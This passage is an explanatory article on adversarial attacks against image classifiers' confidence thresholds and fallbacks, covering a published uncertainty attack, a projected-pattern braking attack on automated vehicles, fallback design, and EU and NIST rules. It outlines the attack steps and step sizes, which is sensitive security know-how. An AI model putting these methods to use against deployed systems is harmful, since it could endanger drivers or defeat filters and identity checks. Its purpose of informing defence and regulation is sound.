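An attack can make a confidence threshold ineffective without changing any predicted label. Suppose a classifier labels four images correctly with confidences between 80% and 95%, and mislabels a fifth with 60%. A threshold of 70% accepts the four correct answers and rejects the wrong one. If an attacker lowers the four confidences to 65% and raises the fifth to 75%, the system accepts only the wrong answer, even though the classifier's accuracy is still 80%.

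Galil and El-Yaniv, in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, published such an attack in 2021. It works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the network's confidence in its own label.
2. If the label is correct, change every pixel value by a small step in the direction that lowers the confidence. If it is wrong, step in the direction that raises it.
3. If the label has changed, undo the step and try a smaller one.

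The attack needs smaller changes than an ordinary one because no image has to cross a decision boundary. It can also partly succeed, since each wrong answer that ends up with higher confidence than a correct one makes the threshold less useful. Galil and El-Yaniv tested it on ImageNet networks, including ones that used dropout sampling, ensembles or a built-in option to reject. With full access to the network, they used steps of 0.00005, 0.0005 and 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1. Only the largest, about 1.3/255, is big enough to survive in an ordinary image file. Under the strongest attack they describe on EfficientNet, about 20% of the network's most confident predictions were wrong.

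For comparison, they show that an unattacked CIFAR-10 network can cut its error rate from about 5% to 0.5% by rejecting the 20% of images it is least confident about. Under attack, an operator who relied on this gain would lose it, and a monitor that tracked only overall accuracy would not detect the loss.

The attacker has to know which of the classifier's answers are wrong. Galil and El-Yaniv acknowledge that this limits large-scale attacks, though a second, accurate model could supply the labels. An attacker who cares about only one outcome doesn't need the labels. Galil and El-Yaniv give the example of a lender that approves the applicants about whom its model is most confident. An attacker who wanted to bankrupt the lender could raise the model's confidence in every approval, whether or not the applicant would repay.

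### What a system can fall back on

A fallback is what the system does when its classifier rejects an image. An attacker who can force rejections can trigger the fallback at will, so it must be safe even when it is not needed. The three kinds of system in the table differ considerably in how safe their fallbacks are in that case.

| System | Typical fallback | Harm if it was unnecessary | Chances to try again |
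|---|---|---|---|
| Automated car | Slow down, stop or hand over to a driver | Danger to traffic behind, blocked road | Every passing car |
| Identity check | Ask for another picture, then call staff | Delay or loss of access | As many as the operator allows |
| Content filter | Hold the picture back | Suppression of a lawful picture | Many, through new accounts |

#### Automated driving

When an automated vehicle can't continue safely, it should reach what engineers call a minimal risk condition, usually by stopping where a crash is unlikely. Stopping is a sensible response to a camera failure on a quiet road, but it takes time and space, and a sudden stop in fast traffic is dangerous.

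*Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots* (University of Florida, 2026) reports that an attacker can trigger an automatic response, such as braking, by projecting a chessboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. Many automated vehicles judge distance by comparing images from two cameras, and repeated shapes make those images hard to match. The pattern therefore made part of the vehicle seem closer than it was. The researchers found the same weakness in several sensors, algorithms and AI models, including all those they tried. They tested the attack in simulations and on a real vehicle at a controlled site.

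The attack fooled a distance estimate rather than a classifier, but it also shows that an attacker can exploit a cautious fallback. A cautious car should brake when something seems too close, but here the attacker wants it to brake, so a more cautious threshold would make the attack easier. Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, warns that an unexpected hard brake could endanger the vehicles behind.

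The pattern is also visible, and a small patch of it in the right place can be enough, so a robustness curve measured at 8/255 doesn't apply to this attack. Ordinary fences can cause the same error. The researchers propose changing the distance calculation so that it recognises repeated patterns and avoids wrong matches. This removes the cause of the error, so the car can avoid a false distance without stopping unnecessarily.

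#### Identity checks and content filters

An identity check has a better fallback, because a person who has been turned away can usually wait. The system can ask for a second picture, then refer the person to a member of staff who checks their face against the document. A rejection then does fairly little harm, and the cost example supports using a detector. But if no staff are available, someone locked out of a bank account at night may suffer more from the rejection than the bank would from an occasional fraud. The second picture also gives an attacker another attempt, so the limit on attempts matters as much as the detector.

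A content filter can fail open, publishing pictures when its classification is uncertain, or fail closed, holding them back. If it fails open, an attacker can get a banned picture published just by lowering the classifier's confidence (an underconfidence attack). If it fails closed, the attacker has to produce a confident error, but anyone who can raise the filter's uncertainty can also fill its review queue. Holding pictures back is safer for the worst material. For ordinary posts, a site that receives millions of pictures might reasonably publish first and check later, since even 1% false rejections would suppress tens of thousands of them.

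### What the law requires

#### Human intervention

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. When the exception is contract or consent, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

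Article 22 can apply when a system rejects an input as well as when it labels one. If a bank's system refuses to recognise a customer and automatically closes the account, the refusal may well count as a significant decision. The right to human intervention helps people wrongly rejected by a detector, because they have a reason to complain, but it does little against successful attacks, because an impostor who has been accepted won't ask for a review.

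The EU is considering changes to the GDPR. The Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that the member states had agreed their position on 21 October. White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that negotiations were still to come, so the existing text was still in force.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems that it classifies as high-risk. The EU AI Act's *Article 14* requires designs that let people oversee these systems effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

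- understand the system's limits and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output
- disregard or reverse that output
- stop the system so that it comes to a halt in a safe state

None of this requires a person to approve every answer. An operator could comply by having staff who watch the system and can stop it, but those staff would probably miss a single adversarial image among 10,000. The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

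#### Fail-safe plans and adversarial inputs

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults. Providers may use backup or fail-safe plans to achieve this, but the Article doesn't require them. Systems must also resist attempts by outsiders to alter their outputs. This explicitly includes measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control adversarial examples.

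Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets no perturbation budget, no minimum robust accuracy and no limit on false rejections. Providers must state their system's accuracy in the instructions for use, and the European Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks. The Act places adversarial examples under cybersecurity, while most of the technical literature places them under robustness. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, set out to connect the legal terms with the technical ones.

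Neither Article applies yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed both. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I. Systems on the market before these dates fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly after them. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change.

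Articles 14 and 15 don't apply directly to cars. Instead, the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes detailed rules under vehicle-approval law. The EU's 2026 amendments moved machinery into the same group, and the Commission must add matching requirements to machinery law that apply by 2 August 2028. Annex III doesn't list content filters, so neither Article applies to most of them.

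Technical standards could eventually turn "appropriate" into something providers can test. A system that meets the official standards will be presumed to comply with the Act. But the standards bodies missed their deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* timeline (2025, updated in October 2026). By October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still developing the others.

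#### NIST's new draft

In the United States, the main official guidance on these attacks comes from NIST, which describes it as voluntary. NIST (2026) released a draft of a new edition on 9 November and is accepting comments until 18 December. According to the announcement, the draft concentrates on attacks on agentic systems, which carry out tasks on their own, and on ways to mitigate them. The draft, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), still lists evasion, NIST's term for attacks that change an input to cause an error, among its keywords. Its stated purpose is to provide a common vocabulary that can inform later standards and practice guides. Until those exist, operators will have to work out how many attacks a detector must catch, or how many rejections a fallback can handle, from the consequences for their particular system.
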